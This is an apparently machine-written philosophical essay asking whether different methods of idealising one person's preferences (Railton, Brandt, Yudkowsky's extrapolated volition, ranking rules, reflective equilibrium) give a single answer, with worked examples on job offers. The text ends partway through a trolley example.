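# Does idealised reflection on one person's preferences give a single answer?

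## What it means to extrapolate a person's preferences

Extrapolating a person's preferences means working out what that person would want under better conditions, such as having more information, more time to think, or a clearer view of themselves. Many philosophers hold that these preferences, rather than the ones people voice, determine what is good for someone. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have borrowed the idea to decide what a very capable machine should aim at on people's behalf. An extrapolation method is any procedure that takes a person as they are and returns the preferences they would have under specified better conditions. There are many such methods, and it is far from obvious that they would all return the same preferences for the same person. Several of the people who proposed them either assumed that they would or left the question open.

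In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) starts from a simple case. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of A Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is for B. He gives four ways of stating what goes wrong if a helper just hands over box A: Fred would have been happier opening B; he will look back and wish he had picked B; he wanted the box with the diamond all along; and he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

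All four give the same answer about Fred, but they can give different answers in other cases, so the general problem is harder than his case suggests. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, recalls that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to losing the ability to think clearly. A helper who went by Freud's comfort would have pressed the drugs on him, while one who went by his informed choice would have accepted his refusal.

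In Yudkowsky's harder version of the example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and he has to say what the code of a benevolent one should look like. To answer, he would need years of study, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky accepts that versions of Fred who lived through those years in different branches of history would probably write different AIs. There may therefore be several better-informed Freds to consult, rather than the single one in the box example.

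### From Sidgwick to Railton

The philosophical idea is much older than the AI proposal. In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered a man who wants champagne and knows it will disagree with him, but does not feel the bad effects in advance. Sidgwick therefore defined a person's good as what he "would now desire and seek" if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and "adequately realised" them in imagination.

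The word "now" matters because some ways of living change what people want. Someone who has sunk into "the life of a contented pig" may never regret it, and that life would pass Yudkowsky's test of looking back and wishing. Sidgwick therefore put the question to the man as he is before he chooses. He thought the resulting definition admissible, but found it closer to common sense to add that reason itself dictates the pursuit of one's good.

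In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), John Rawls applied Sidgwick's test to whole plans of life. The best plan for a person is the one he would adopt if he had complete information, made "no errors of calculation or reasoning", and reflected carefully on what it would be like to carry out each plan. Rawls also assumed a good deal of consistency from the start, since his chooser can compare any two plans and has transitive preferences (if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C).

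In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt described a procedure for making information vivid, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that a person repeatedly faces the relevant information, in an "ideally vivid" way and at a suitable time, with no praise, reward, prestige or induced relaxation to sway them. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it survives this treatment or arises from it.

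Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, put more weight on the quality of the thinking. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew every fact that mattered, thought as carefully as they could, and were in the right frame of mind for choosing rationally.

In his 1986 paper "Moral Realism", Peter Railton changed the account so that the improved person chooses for the actual person, not for himself. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about himself and his circumstances. A becomes A+, who has "complete and vivid knowledge" and makes no mistakes in fitting means to ends. What A+ wants for himself is no use to A. For instance, A+ does not want more information because he already has all of it,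 while A may need some badly. So Railton asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's place. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Philosophers call accounts of this kind ideal adviser theories. On these theories, what is good for a person is determined by what an imagined, fully informed and rational version of that person would advise. Philosophers have objected to such theories for decades and still do. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that Railton's account can achieve all of its own goals.

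The five conditions would surely give the same result for Lonnie's milk, but they can give different results for a compulsion. Sennett points out that a man who eats compulsively, fully aware of the danger, has a rational desire by Brandt's test if no amount of vivid information changes it. Brandt accepted this for desires that people learn very firmly when young. Harsanyi refuses to count a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands over and over as a real preference. Given the same person with the same stubborn desire and all the facts, Brandt's method would keep the desire and Harsanyi's would exclude it.

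### Extrapolated volition for one person

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recommended theories of this kind as a promising approach to machine ethics because human values are complex and hard to specify directly. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay is the best-known attempt at such a theory. He proposed it for humanity as a whole, but its clauses start from individuals, and most of them make sense for Fred alone.

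- If Fred *knew more*, he would ask for box B.
- If he *thought faster*, he might abandon an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for getting a banana, in favour of a simple one that another week's thought would have shown him.
- If he *were more the person he wished he were*, some of his desires would go. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred in him he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
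- If he *had grown up farther together* with other people, he would have argued with them and learned from them. This clause is mainly about humanity, but it bears on Fred too, since nobody forms their views alone in a padded cell.
- The method should also extrapolate Fred *as he wishes*, counting only those desires and traits that he would want it to count.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, reduces the individual part to three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge. Its example of self-knowledge is someone who campaigns against green shoes and believes he does so out of goodness of heart. He would stop if he saw a printout of his emotions and found bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. The article adds some self-control to the self-knowledge, and notes that this raises the question of which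 parts of a person should control which other parts.

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that turns facts about Fred's mind into a statement of Fred's volition a "dynamic", which is another term for an extrapolation method. He notes that the label guarantees nothing, since one could replace Fred with a potted plant, read a message in the waving of its leaves, and call that a dynamic too. There must therefore be some constraint on which methods are admissible, and the clauses above are a first attempt at one.

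He also proposed three measures of how an extrapolation can go badly, and admitted that they were ad hoc.

*Spread* is unpredictability in the result. There is no spread if Fred will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, but there is if he has a 30% chance of wanting one.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, Fred would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain that he wanted one if he didn't.

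*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is today. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible.

Spread is the measure closest to the question of whether there is a single answer, but it doesn't measure uniqueness directly. Yudkowsky counts outcomes as spread if they depend on quantum chance, if they are fixed but unknown, or if they would take too much computation to work out. In the last two cases, a method may have exactly one answer that nobody can find. Two methods may also give different answers for Fred even though neither has any spread. Spread describes the behaviour of one method, so disagreement between methods has to be checked separately.

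Yudkowsky meant spread, muddle and distance to affect the AI's actions, weakening a "do this" much faster than a "don't". Suppose, he writes, that our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% probability of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we could follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the same essay he moved these weightings out of the starting design because he feared they would make a bad start too hard to correct. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

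### Idealised persons and extrapolated persons

Discussions of "ideal" preferences often confuse two ways of arriving at the better-placed version of Fred, which Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 distinguished in a 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong. An idealised person is a version of someone stipulated to have certain traits, such as infinite speed of thought or knowledge of everything that follows from what they know. An extrapolated person is whoever the actual person would become after certain changes or experiences, and need not be ideal in any respect.

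Railton's A+ is mostly an idealised person, because Railton lists his powers without saying how he came by them. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is a process that produces an extrapolated person. Reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together, also produces an extrapolated person.

An idealised person and an extrapolated person can each fail to be unique, for different reasons. The list of traits that defines an idealised person may be too short to settle what that person wants. Two people might both know everything, reason without error and have a fair claim to be Fred, and still want different things. The process that produces an extrapolated person may run in more than one way, either because chance affects it or because the same facts, arguments or experiences arrive in a different order. If the end point depends on that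 order, the process is path dependent. Adding traits to the list would help with the first problem but not with path dependence, which would require fixing the order or showing that it makes no difference.

Yudkowsky, replying to crazy88 and Muehlhauser, doubted that either notion is enough for his purpose. A model accurate enough to predict a person's decisions would be messy. Giving it infinite knowledge would not make its advice consistent, and neither would changing one part of it and running it forward in time.

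### The result as definition and the result as evidence

In the same essay, crazy88 and Muehlhauser distinguish two uses of the result. Ideal adviser theorists want to define a person's good. On their view, for something to be good for Fred just is for Fred's adviser to recommend it. An AI designer may want only a technique by which a machine can learn what is of value to Fred with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. In that case, the result is evidence about Fred's good and may be wrong.

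Extrapolated volition serves both as a theory of ethics and as a proposal about what to build, and LessWrong's page on the ethical theory keeps the two apart. It identifies "right", for one person at one moment, with the result of extrapolating that person. A pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right, because "right" would still refer to the result of extrapolating you as you actually are. Sidgwick's "now" has a similar effect.

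A single answer matters most when what is better for a person is defined as what they would prefer after ideal reflection. Suppose two methods have an equal claim to count as ideal reflection, and Fred would prefer a life in Detroit after one and a life in Salt Lake City after the other. The definition then contradicts itself, because it implies that each life is better for Fred than the other. Rawls avoids this problem by supposing in a footnote, "for simplicity", that there is "one and only one plan" that the person would choose.

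Railton addressed this more directly, also in a footnote. He thought that if A+ found several sets of wants equally appealing, A's good would be plural, which would be harmless. He was more worried about whether the description of A+ is definite enough to settle what A+ wants at all. He tentatively answered that we seem to know how a person's desires would change after one limited change of belief. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long chain of such changes might then lead to A+, provided that their order makes no difference in the end, which Railton called a big "if".

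The demand for a single answer may be too strict, since what is good for a person may be as vague as what counts as a heap of sand. That vagueness seems to justify a definition that leaves some comparisons open, but not one that ranks the same two lives in opposite orders depending on which admissible method is used, unless its defenders are willing to say that neither life is better for Fred.

An AI system can act for Fred without a single answer to every question about his preferences. Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No single ranking fits those choices. A helper can still make sure that the pizza is not poisoned, which the person certainly wants, and let them choose the topping. The helper only needs the methods of extrapolation to agree on the preference that determines its action, so they can disagree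 about toppings.

This is less reassuring the more the system has to decide, because a system that shapes the rest of Fred's life cannot leave as many questions open as one that only brings him his dinner. Evidence about Fred's good also helps only if there is something for it to be evidence of. If two methods disagree, the disagreement alone does not show whether one of them has measured his good badly or there is no single thing to measure. Yudkowsky wrote that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition might settle into different end points, each consistent by its own standards, or might all converge on "essentially the same endpoint". He did not claim to know which to expect.

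## What would count as a unique result, with a small worked case

Nobody can say whether different definitions of Fred's volition settle on one end point without first saying what has to match. At least four things affect the preferences that an extrapolation returns: the person, the moment at which the method takes them, the method, and the order of its steps. In symbols,

R = F(p, t, m, o)

where p is the person, t the moment, m the method, o the order, and R the preferences that come out. Holding Fred fixed and varying the other three gives three separate tests.

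- *Agreement across methods.* Run Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy on Fred as he is today, then start afresh and consult Railton's A+ instead. The methods agree if R is the same for every admissible m.
- *Independence of order.* Keep to one method and shuffle the facts, arguments or experiences. The method is independent of order if R stays the same for every admissible o.
- *Independence of starting moment.* Run the same method on Fred at thirty and on Fred at forty, and compare.

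The process may also never end for some people, leaving F without a value. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an essay on turning one person's contradictory values into a single goal for an AI, gives the example of people who object on principle to being told what they want. Whatever the AI computes, they will want something else, and if it computes again to account for their objection, they will object again. The essay tentatively suggests that an AI may as well ignore an objection that would be equally strong whatever it computed.

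A unique result requires the process to end, the methods to agree and the order to make no difference. A further requirement is that the result not depend on when the reflection starts. If Fred's values change in his thirties, he may have one definite answer at thirty and another at forty. Sidgwick's definition allows this because its "now" fixes a date, but anyone planning Fred's whole life would still have to choose between the two answers. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing "can necessarily be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint".

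Whether each person has a unique result is a separate question from whether people agree with each other, which is a matter of varying p. If every method sends Fred to Detroit and Steve to Salt Lake City, each man has a unique result, but they disagree. If one method sends both men to Detroit and another sends both to Salt Lake City, they agree under either method, but neither has a unique result.

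Stability is also different from uniqueness. A result is stable if running the same method again doesn't change it. Fred may settle firmly on Detroit under one procedure and just as firmly on Salt Lake City under another. Feeling sure after long reflection is evidence that the reflection has stopped, but not that it could only have stopped at that answer.

### Grades of agreement

Methods can agree to different degrees. At the strictest level, they rank every option identically. Below that, they may agree on the best option but not on the rest, which is enough if Fred only has to pick one. Lower still, they may agree only on what to reject, as with Arbital's poisoned pizza. Each method ranks a different option first, but all of them place some of the same options at the bottom.

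A result can also be partly unique. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) imagine gourmets who can't settle the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. A ranking of those foods is reliable between the two groups but not within them. One person's extrapolated preferences could easily follow the same pattern.

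Methods can also agree simply because one of them ranks very few pairs of options. *The transitive core* (Nishimura 2018) treats a repair method as a function that takes preferences that may run in a circle and returns preferences that do not. The function may leave a pair unranked where the evidence conflicts too much. One such function leaves every pair unranked, whatever the person chose, so no other method could contradict it, but it would be no use to Fred. Any report that several methods agree should therefore state how many pairs they rank.

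### Three job offers

Suppose Fred has three job offers, A, B and C. A and B differ mainly in the commute, and he prefers A to B with strength 1. B and C differ mainly in the colleagues, and he prefers B to C with strength 2. C pays far more than A, and he prefers C to A with strength 5. Putting these strengths on one scale is already a generous assumption. His preferences run in a circle, so any method that returns a full ranking must overrule at least one of them.

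There are six possible rankings (ABC means A first, then B, then C).

| Ranking | Judgements it overrules | Total strength overruled |
|---|---|---|
| BCA | A over B | 1 |
| CAB | B over C | 2 |
| CBA | A over B; B over C | 3 |
| ABC | C over A | 5 |
| BAC | A over B; C over A | 6 |
| ACB | B over C; C over A | 7 |

One natural policy is to change as few of Fred's judgements as possible. That leaves a three-way tie between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each of which overrules one judgement and puts a different job first.

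A second policy, overruling as little total strength as possible, gives BCA. Both policies are versions of Kemeny's rule, which social choice theorists devised for elections and which selects the ranking with the fewest pairwise mismatches with the ballots. Jiang and colleagues show that the weighted version amounts to removing every circle by reversing judgements with the least total strength. They also note that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general when there are many options.

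Least-squares ranking works differently. It gives each job a score, chosen so that the differences between scores come as close as possible to the strengths Fred reported, and it measures closeness by the sum of the squared errors. With three options and every pair compared, a job's score is the sum of its margins over the other two, divided by three:

- C: (5 − 2)/3 = 1
- B: (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3
- A: (1 − 5)/3 = −4/3

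The ranking is CBA. When every voter ranks every candidate, least squares gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century method that awards points for each place on a ballot.

Kemeny's rule resolves the conflict by dropping Fred's weakest judgement and keeping the others, whereas least squares spreads the error evenly around the loop. Fred's strengths add up to 8 around the loop, but the differences between any three scores must add up to 0, so the fit misses each judgement by 8/3. That is more than the strength of his preference for B over C, so the fit ranks C above B. One can argue for BCA because it keeps as much as possible of what Fred told us, or for CBA because C has the best overall record, beating A by a lot and losing to B by a little. Neither argument contains a logical error.

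Jiang and colleagues would warn Fred against relying on his scores. They use the remaining error to judge whether a ranking is meaningful, and they think no reasonable overall ranking may exist when that error is large. Fred's squared strengths sum to 1 + 4 + 25 = 30, and the circular part accounts for 3 × (8/3)², or about 21.3, which is 71% of the total. Jiang and colleagues add that such circles need not be noise, since even one person can produce them by using several criteria.

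Kemeny's rule and the Borda count can't disagree about everything. Jiang and colleagues cite Saari and Merlin's 2000 theorem that the Kemeny winner always ranks above the Kemeny loser under the Borda count, and the Borda winner above the Borda loser under Kemeny's rule. Moving the top option of a Kemeny ranking to the bottom can't improve the ranking, so that option's margins over the others must add up to at least zero, and by the same reasoning the bottom option's must add up to at most zero. For Fred, this means B must score above A. Nothing else constrains the two rankings, so with fifty options they could look very different in between.

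The repaired rankings BCA and CBA therefore fail the two stricter grades of agreement but pass the loosest, since both put A last. If ABC and CAB are also admissible, the rankings fail the loosest grade too, because no pair of jobs appears in the same order in all four. Nishimura's favoured method, the transitive core, leaves all three jobs unranked. It ranks one option above another only if no third option gives conflicting evidence about the pair, and here the third job does so for every pair.

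Kułakowski, Mazurek and Strada (2020) point out in *On the similarity between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method* that all the usual methods of deriving scores from pairwise comparisons give the same scores when the strengths fit together exactly. An exact fit requires more than the absence of a circle. If Fred preferred A to B by 1, B to C by 10 and A to C by 1, there would be no circle and Kemeny's rule would give ABC, but least squares would put B first.

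*Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (2026) describes an earlier simulation with three to seven options and low levels of inconsistency. The rankings differed only slightly between methods, and contradictions affected only options with close scores. Contradictions became more likely as the inconsistency and the number of options grew. These results are fairly reassuring for anyone whose preferences are nearly consistent, but less so for an extrapolation that has to rank whole lives, where there are a great many options and it is hard to know how inconsistent the comparisons would be.

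An objector may reply that some methods are better than others and that we should find the right one. Economists have tried to do this by listing properties that any sensible method should have and proving that only one method has them all. Nishimura uses six properties and gets the transitive core. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, use seven and get a different method. Theirs picks the ranking with the fewest swaps, counting one swap for each option that Fred passed over although the ranking places it above the one he chose.

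Apesteguia and Ballester show how far the answers can diverge. Suppose that 45% of a person's recorded choices are x over y and 45% are y over z. In another 5% the person picks y from all three, and in the last 5% picks z over x. Their fewest-swaps method ranks the options x, y, z. A rule that ranks one option above another if the person never chose the second when the first was available puts z above x, because the person never chose x when z was available. The transitive core puts y above x. Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that their method almost never produces ties. A method can therefore give a single answer for practically everyone and still contradict other methods. The argument is then about which properties a method should have, rather than about Fred's preferences, and people can disagree about those properties too.

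### Accepting judgements one at a time

Each method so far has been applied to all of Fred's judgements at once. But people usually consider one thing, accept it, and then require later thoughts to fit what they have already accepted.

The political theorist List (2002) formalised this in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. A person starts with a disposition to accept or not accept each of a set of propositions, and considers them one at a time in some order. If the propositions they have already accepted settle the next one, they follow that result, even against their disposition. Otherwise they follow their disposition.

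In the job-offer case, Fred treats transitivity as a rule he won't give up. If he starts with A over B and then B over C, he is committed to A over C, so he has to reject his strong preference for C over A. The result is ABC. If he leaves A over B until last, he gets BCA, and if he leaves B over C until last, he gets CAB. He can consider the three preferences in six orders, and each ranking results from two of them. Any job can end up ranked first, even though Fred makes no invalid inference and learns nothing new.

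List's own example for a single person is more about values. The person is inclined to accept that young people should be free to decide their life plans after school, and that this freedom would make compulsory national service unjustifiable. He is also inclined to accept that such service reduces crime by the young, that reducing crime would justify it, and that it is justifiable. If he starts with the claims about freedom, he concludes that the service is unjustifiable and has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with the claims about crime, he concludes that it is justifiable and has to deny that young people should be free to decide their life plans.

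List calls path dependence weak if considering the propositions in two different orders gives different results, for example if the person accepts a proposition under one order and leaves it open under the other. He calls it strong if one order leads the person to accept a proposition and another leads them to accept its negation. He proves that strong path dependence on a proposition occurs if and only if one consistent set of the person's starting dispositions implies the proposition and another implies its negation. It therefore cannot occur if all the person's dispositions can be true together.

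List's theorem should encourage believers in a single answer, because it traces the trouble to a fault that idealised reflection is supposed to remove. But whether removing that fault gives a single answer is still in question, since the order in which Fred removes it decides which judgement he gives up. The theorem also holds a person's dispositions fixed, so it doesn't cover experiences that change what the person is disposed to accept.

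We might be able to rule out most orders. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, separate the orders that are logically possible from those that a person would follow under some actual conditions, and there may be far fewer of the latter. We could also require Fred to take his strongest judgements first, which gives BCA, the same result as overruling the least strength. This removes the dependence on order, but only by building one order into the method, and we would have to show a defender of some other order why strength should have priority over, say, generality.

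Averaging over every order also removes the dependence on order. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* does this for values that approve or disapprove of one another. It adjusts each value's weight by the endorsements of the values that come before it in a given order, then averages over all orders. If Fred averages each job's rank across his six orders, he is back at the three-way tie.

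### Conflicting criteria and Arrow's theorem

Fred's circle came from comparing different pairs of jobs on different features. A circle can also arise when he uses the same criteria throughout. Suppose the jobs rank, from best to worst, ABC on commute, BCA on colleagues and CAB on pay. A is better than B on two of the three criteria, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two, so he has circular preferences if he prefers whichever job is better on most criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) credits Kenneth May (1954) with this explanation of circular preferences in individuals. It has the same structure as Condorcet's voting paradox, with criteria in place of voters.

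The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Translated to one person with at least three options and more than one criterion, his theorem concerns methods that derive an overall ranking from the rankings by each criterion. It is natural to want such a method to

- work for any combination of rankings by the criteria;
- always return a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle;
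- place one option above another whenever every criterion does;
- let no single criterion settle every comparison by itself;
- compare any two options only by how the criteria rank those two.

No method meets all five conditions. The methods above give up the last one, which Arrow called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If offer A falls through, Fred takes B, because he prefers it to C. While A is still available, least squares puts C above B, even though A comes last. Kemeny's rule also violates this condition, since it puts B above A only because C is available. Any method that fully ranks Fred's three jobs must let the third job change the order of at least one pair, because following his judgement of every pair would bring back the circle.

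*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a person's preferences as built up from many patterns of social approval and disapproval, through an Arrow-style aggregation inside each individual. It notes that independence often fails for individual preferences anyway, so the theorem is not very surprising. That seems right about actual people, but it is less clear whether an idealised Fred's preferences should depend on a job he is never going to take. Binder instead asks under which conditions a person can form a transitive, all-things-considered preference out of several conflicting "identities".

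The philosopher Susan Hurley rejected the first condition for moral values. She argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter who can change his mind, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a method need not handle every combination of rankings. This is a good reply for someone deliberating once with fixed criteria, but a weaker one for an extrapolation method, which has to work for people with different tastes, and for the same person before and after he learns something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites work by Michael Morreau on choosing between scientific theories, where related impossibility theorems for a single fixed set of rankings may apply even if Arrow's own does not.

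Fred can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using more information than rankings. If he grades each job on each criterion, for example as "good" or "poor", he can rank the jobs by their middle grade. With an odd number of criteria, this satisfies suitably reworded versions of all Arrow's conditions, but it works only if "good" means the same for a commute as for a salary. Strengths of preference help too, though Amartya Sen showed that they are not enough unless they can be compared between voters, or in Fred's case between criteria.

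The strengths of Fred's preferences, 1, 2 and 5, are comparable by assumption. Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method using rankings alone can meet all of its conditions, therefore does not apply to his three job offers. But there are several reasonable methods for combining comparable strengths, and they disagree. Kemeny's rule and least squares, for example, give Fred different jobs. Having the various idealised Freds vote would only add another method.

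### Informing first or repairing first

Suppose Fred finds out that the salary in offer C was a misprint. His preference for C over A by 5 becomes a preference for A over C by 3, and nothing else changes. If he takes this into account before making any repairs, he prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 2 and A to C by 3. His preferences no longer form a circle and their strengths add up exactly (1 + 2 = 3), so both versions of Kemeny's rule, least squares, the transitive core and one-by-one acceptance in any order all give ABC.

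Fred's case proves that consistency alone does not select an answer, because someone who demands a consistent ranking of his original judgements can still choose among several. People who want consistency are, in words that Gold and List quote from Tversky and Kahneman, "often uncertain how to resolve detected inconsistencies". The case does not prove that real conflicts survive better information. Fred's conflict disappeared as soon as he read the right salary, and perhaps most do. But information can also create conflicts. If the misprint had instead shown the lower salary for C, and Fred had later learned that C paid the higher one, he would have gone from a consistent ranking into the circle.

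If Fred repairs the conflict before he reads the correct salary, he first reverses his preference for A over B, since that overrules the least strength. This gives BCA. Then he reads the correct salary, and C over A becomes A over C. He now has B over A, A over C and B over C, which is BAC. No conflict remains to make him look again, so he takes job B. Had he read the correction first, he would have taken A. He gave up his preference for A over B only because it clashed with a strong preference for C over A, and he has not restored it even though that strong preference rested on a misprint.

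Not every repair method has this defect. Suppose Fred repairs his judgements by least squares, treats the correction as a shift of 8 points towards A (from 5 against to 3 in favour), and then fits the scores again. He gets A 4/3, B 1/3 and C −5/3, the same scores he would get if he read the correction first. Least squares is linear, so the early repair removes only the circular part of his judgements, which the final fit would have discarded. This depends on each fact adding a fixed amount to the strength of a comparison. If the fact instead resets the comparison to "A over C by 3", regardless of its previous value, the second fit gives A 4/9, B 1/3 and C −7/9. The order is still ABC, but A and B are now nearly level.

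A similar dispute exists about humanity as a whole. The essay *CEV* treats the tension between coherence and extrapolation as a question of which to do first. It recommends making humanity's volition coherent before extrapolating it, on the grounds that people's ideals drift further apart the more one extrapolates. One commenter preferred the reverse order, since agreement might come more easily after extrapolation. For Fred alone, the misprint is a reason to inform him first, or at least to keep a record of his original judgements and redo the repair whenever he learns something. But he may have to answer the job offers before he has all the facts. He then has to repair the judgements he has, and if he accepts a job as a result, the job may already have changed him by the time he learns more.

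## Reflective equilibrium in theory and in simulation

Fred's three job offers set particular preferences against one another. Most people also hold general principles, such as "never take a job just for the money", and these can clash with their judgements about particular cases. Reflective equilibrium is the best-known method for settling such clashes. A person moves back and forth between judgements and principles, changing whichever they are more willing to give up, until the two fit together. Philosophers mostly use it for moral questions, but it works the same way for judgements about what sort of life to want.

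Nelson Goodman described the procedure for rules of logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We change a rule if it permits an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't change. Rawls applied the idea to justice and named it reflective equilibrium. He started from considered judgements, which are those a person makes in good conditions for judging. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, sums up these conditions as the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. The person is reasonably well informed, isn't scared or upset, and doesn't stand to gain from the answer. Considered judgements can be about single cases or broad principles, and all are open to revision.

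Rawls also distinguished a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that match their initial judgements and smooths out a few irregularities. In the wide version, they consider every principle they could plausibly adopt and all the relevant arguments for each, drawing on their other beliefs about people and the world. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this process. The wide version resembles idealised reflection, while the narrow one mostly tidies up what the person already thinks.

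### Settled for now or settled for good

"Reflective equilibrium" has two easily confused meanings. Philosophers usually mean a fit between judgements and principles that lasts until something new comes up. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, there "need be no assurance" that the equilibrium is stable. People who write about extrapolated volition tend to mean a final state that no further argument would disturb.

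Anyone who has made up their mind has reached a temporary equilibrium. An extrapolation method needs a final one, and nothing in the method's description guarantees that a person has exactly one. Fred may have several final equilibria if the order in which he hears arguments matters. He may have none if he keeps returning to old arguments and changing his mind. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, call people who never settle "the ultimate fence-sitters". It is therefore safer to speak of the set of Fred's final equilibria, which may be empty, than of his reflective equilibrium.

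According to Knight, Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect which principles the person settles on, but he then set the matter aside.

### The case for path dependence

In a 2010 paper, the philosophers Kelly and McGrath distinguished convergence within a person, who has a single starting point, from convergence between people with different starting points, which requires convergence within each person. They granted convergence within a person for the sake of argument and argued against convergence between people. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, points out that convergence within a person is the same as convergence among several people who share a starting point. We can therefore use a simulation of ten identical people to learn about ten runs of Fred.

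Other philosophers have denied that even one person's reflection converges. Bonevac (2004) drew on belief revision theory, the formal study of how to change a set of beliefs that has become inconsistent. Freivogel credits him and McPherson with two reasons to expect path dependence. First, the order of the steps may matter, as it did when Fred considered his job preferences one at a time. Second, the method often leaves open which step to take. When a principle clashes with a judgement, the method allows Fred to give up either one, and his choice affects which clashes he meets later.

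In *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium*, McPherson concludes from formal considerations of this sort and from empirical ones that there is "nothing even minimally determinate" that counts as someone's psychology in wide reflective equilibrium. The formal considerations alone don't seem to support so strong a conclusion. They show that Fred's reflection can branch, but not how often it does, or whether the branches end far apart or meet again.

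T. M. Scanlon, a defender of the method, accepts that there may be conflicting equilibria. On his view, we should go back to the point where two lines of reflection diverged and ask which choice there was better. If both were fine, both conclusions may be equally justified. This is a good answer if the method is meant to justify beliefs, but it helps less if the equilibrium is meant to define what is good for Fred, because two equally justified equilibria could still rank Detroit and Salt Lake City in opposite orders. An idealised Fred could compare his two histories and look for a mistake at the point where they diverged, but there may not be one.

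### A formal model

Until recently, the two sides could only argue from examples, because nobody had stated reflective equilibrium precisely enough to run it. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) sets it out as a procedure for a computer.

The model starts with a fixed stock of sentences about some topic, including their negations, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. These never include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contain subtler contradictions. A *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same stock, and its content is everything that follows from those principles.

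Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, score a combination of commitments and theory. N is the number of sentences in the stock, not counting negations.

- *Account* measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as 1 mismatch, and each implication that the person has not accepted counts as 0.3. Account is 1 − (mismatches/N)².
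- *Systematicity* rewards theories that say a lot with few principles. It is 1 − ((number of principles − 1)/(number of sentences in the content))².
- *Faithfulness* measures how much of the starting point survives. Each initial commitment that the person has dropped or reversed counts as 1 loss, and new commitments cost nothing. Faithfulness is 1 − (losses/N)².

The overall score is a weighted sum,

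Z = w₁ × account + w₂ × systematicity + w₃ × faithfulness,

where the weights add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method, the topic or the person should set them.

The person holds their commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z, then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. If several options tie, they choose one at random. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything. Since Z never falls and there are finitely many combinations, the process always stops, so everyone in the model eventually settles on a theory and a set of commitments.

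The process may stop at a combination that is not the best one available. A *full equilibrium* is a combination whose theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else, and no other combination does better on Z.

### Fred and the trolley

Freivogel illustrates the model with four sentences based on an article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Suppose Fred starts with three judgements:

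- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- A bystander at a switch may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

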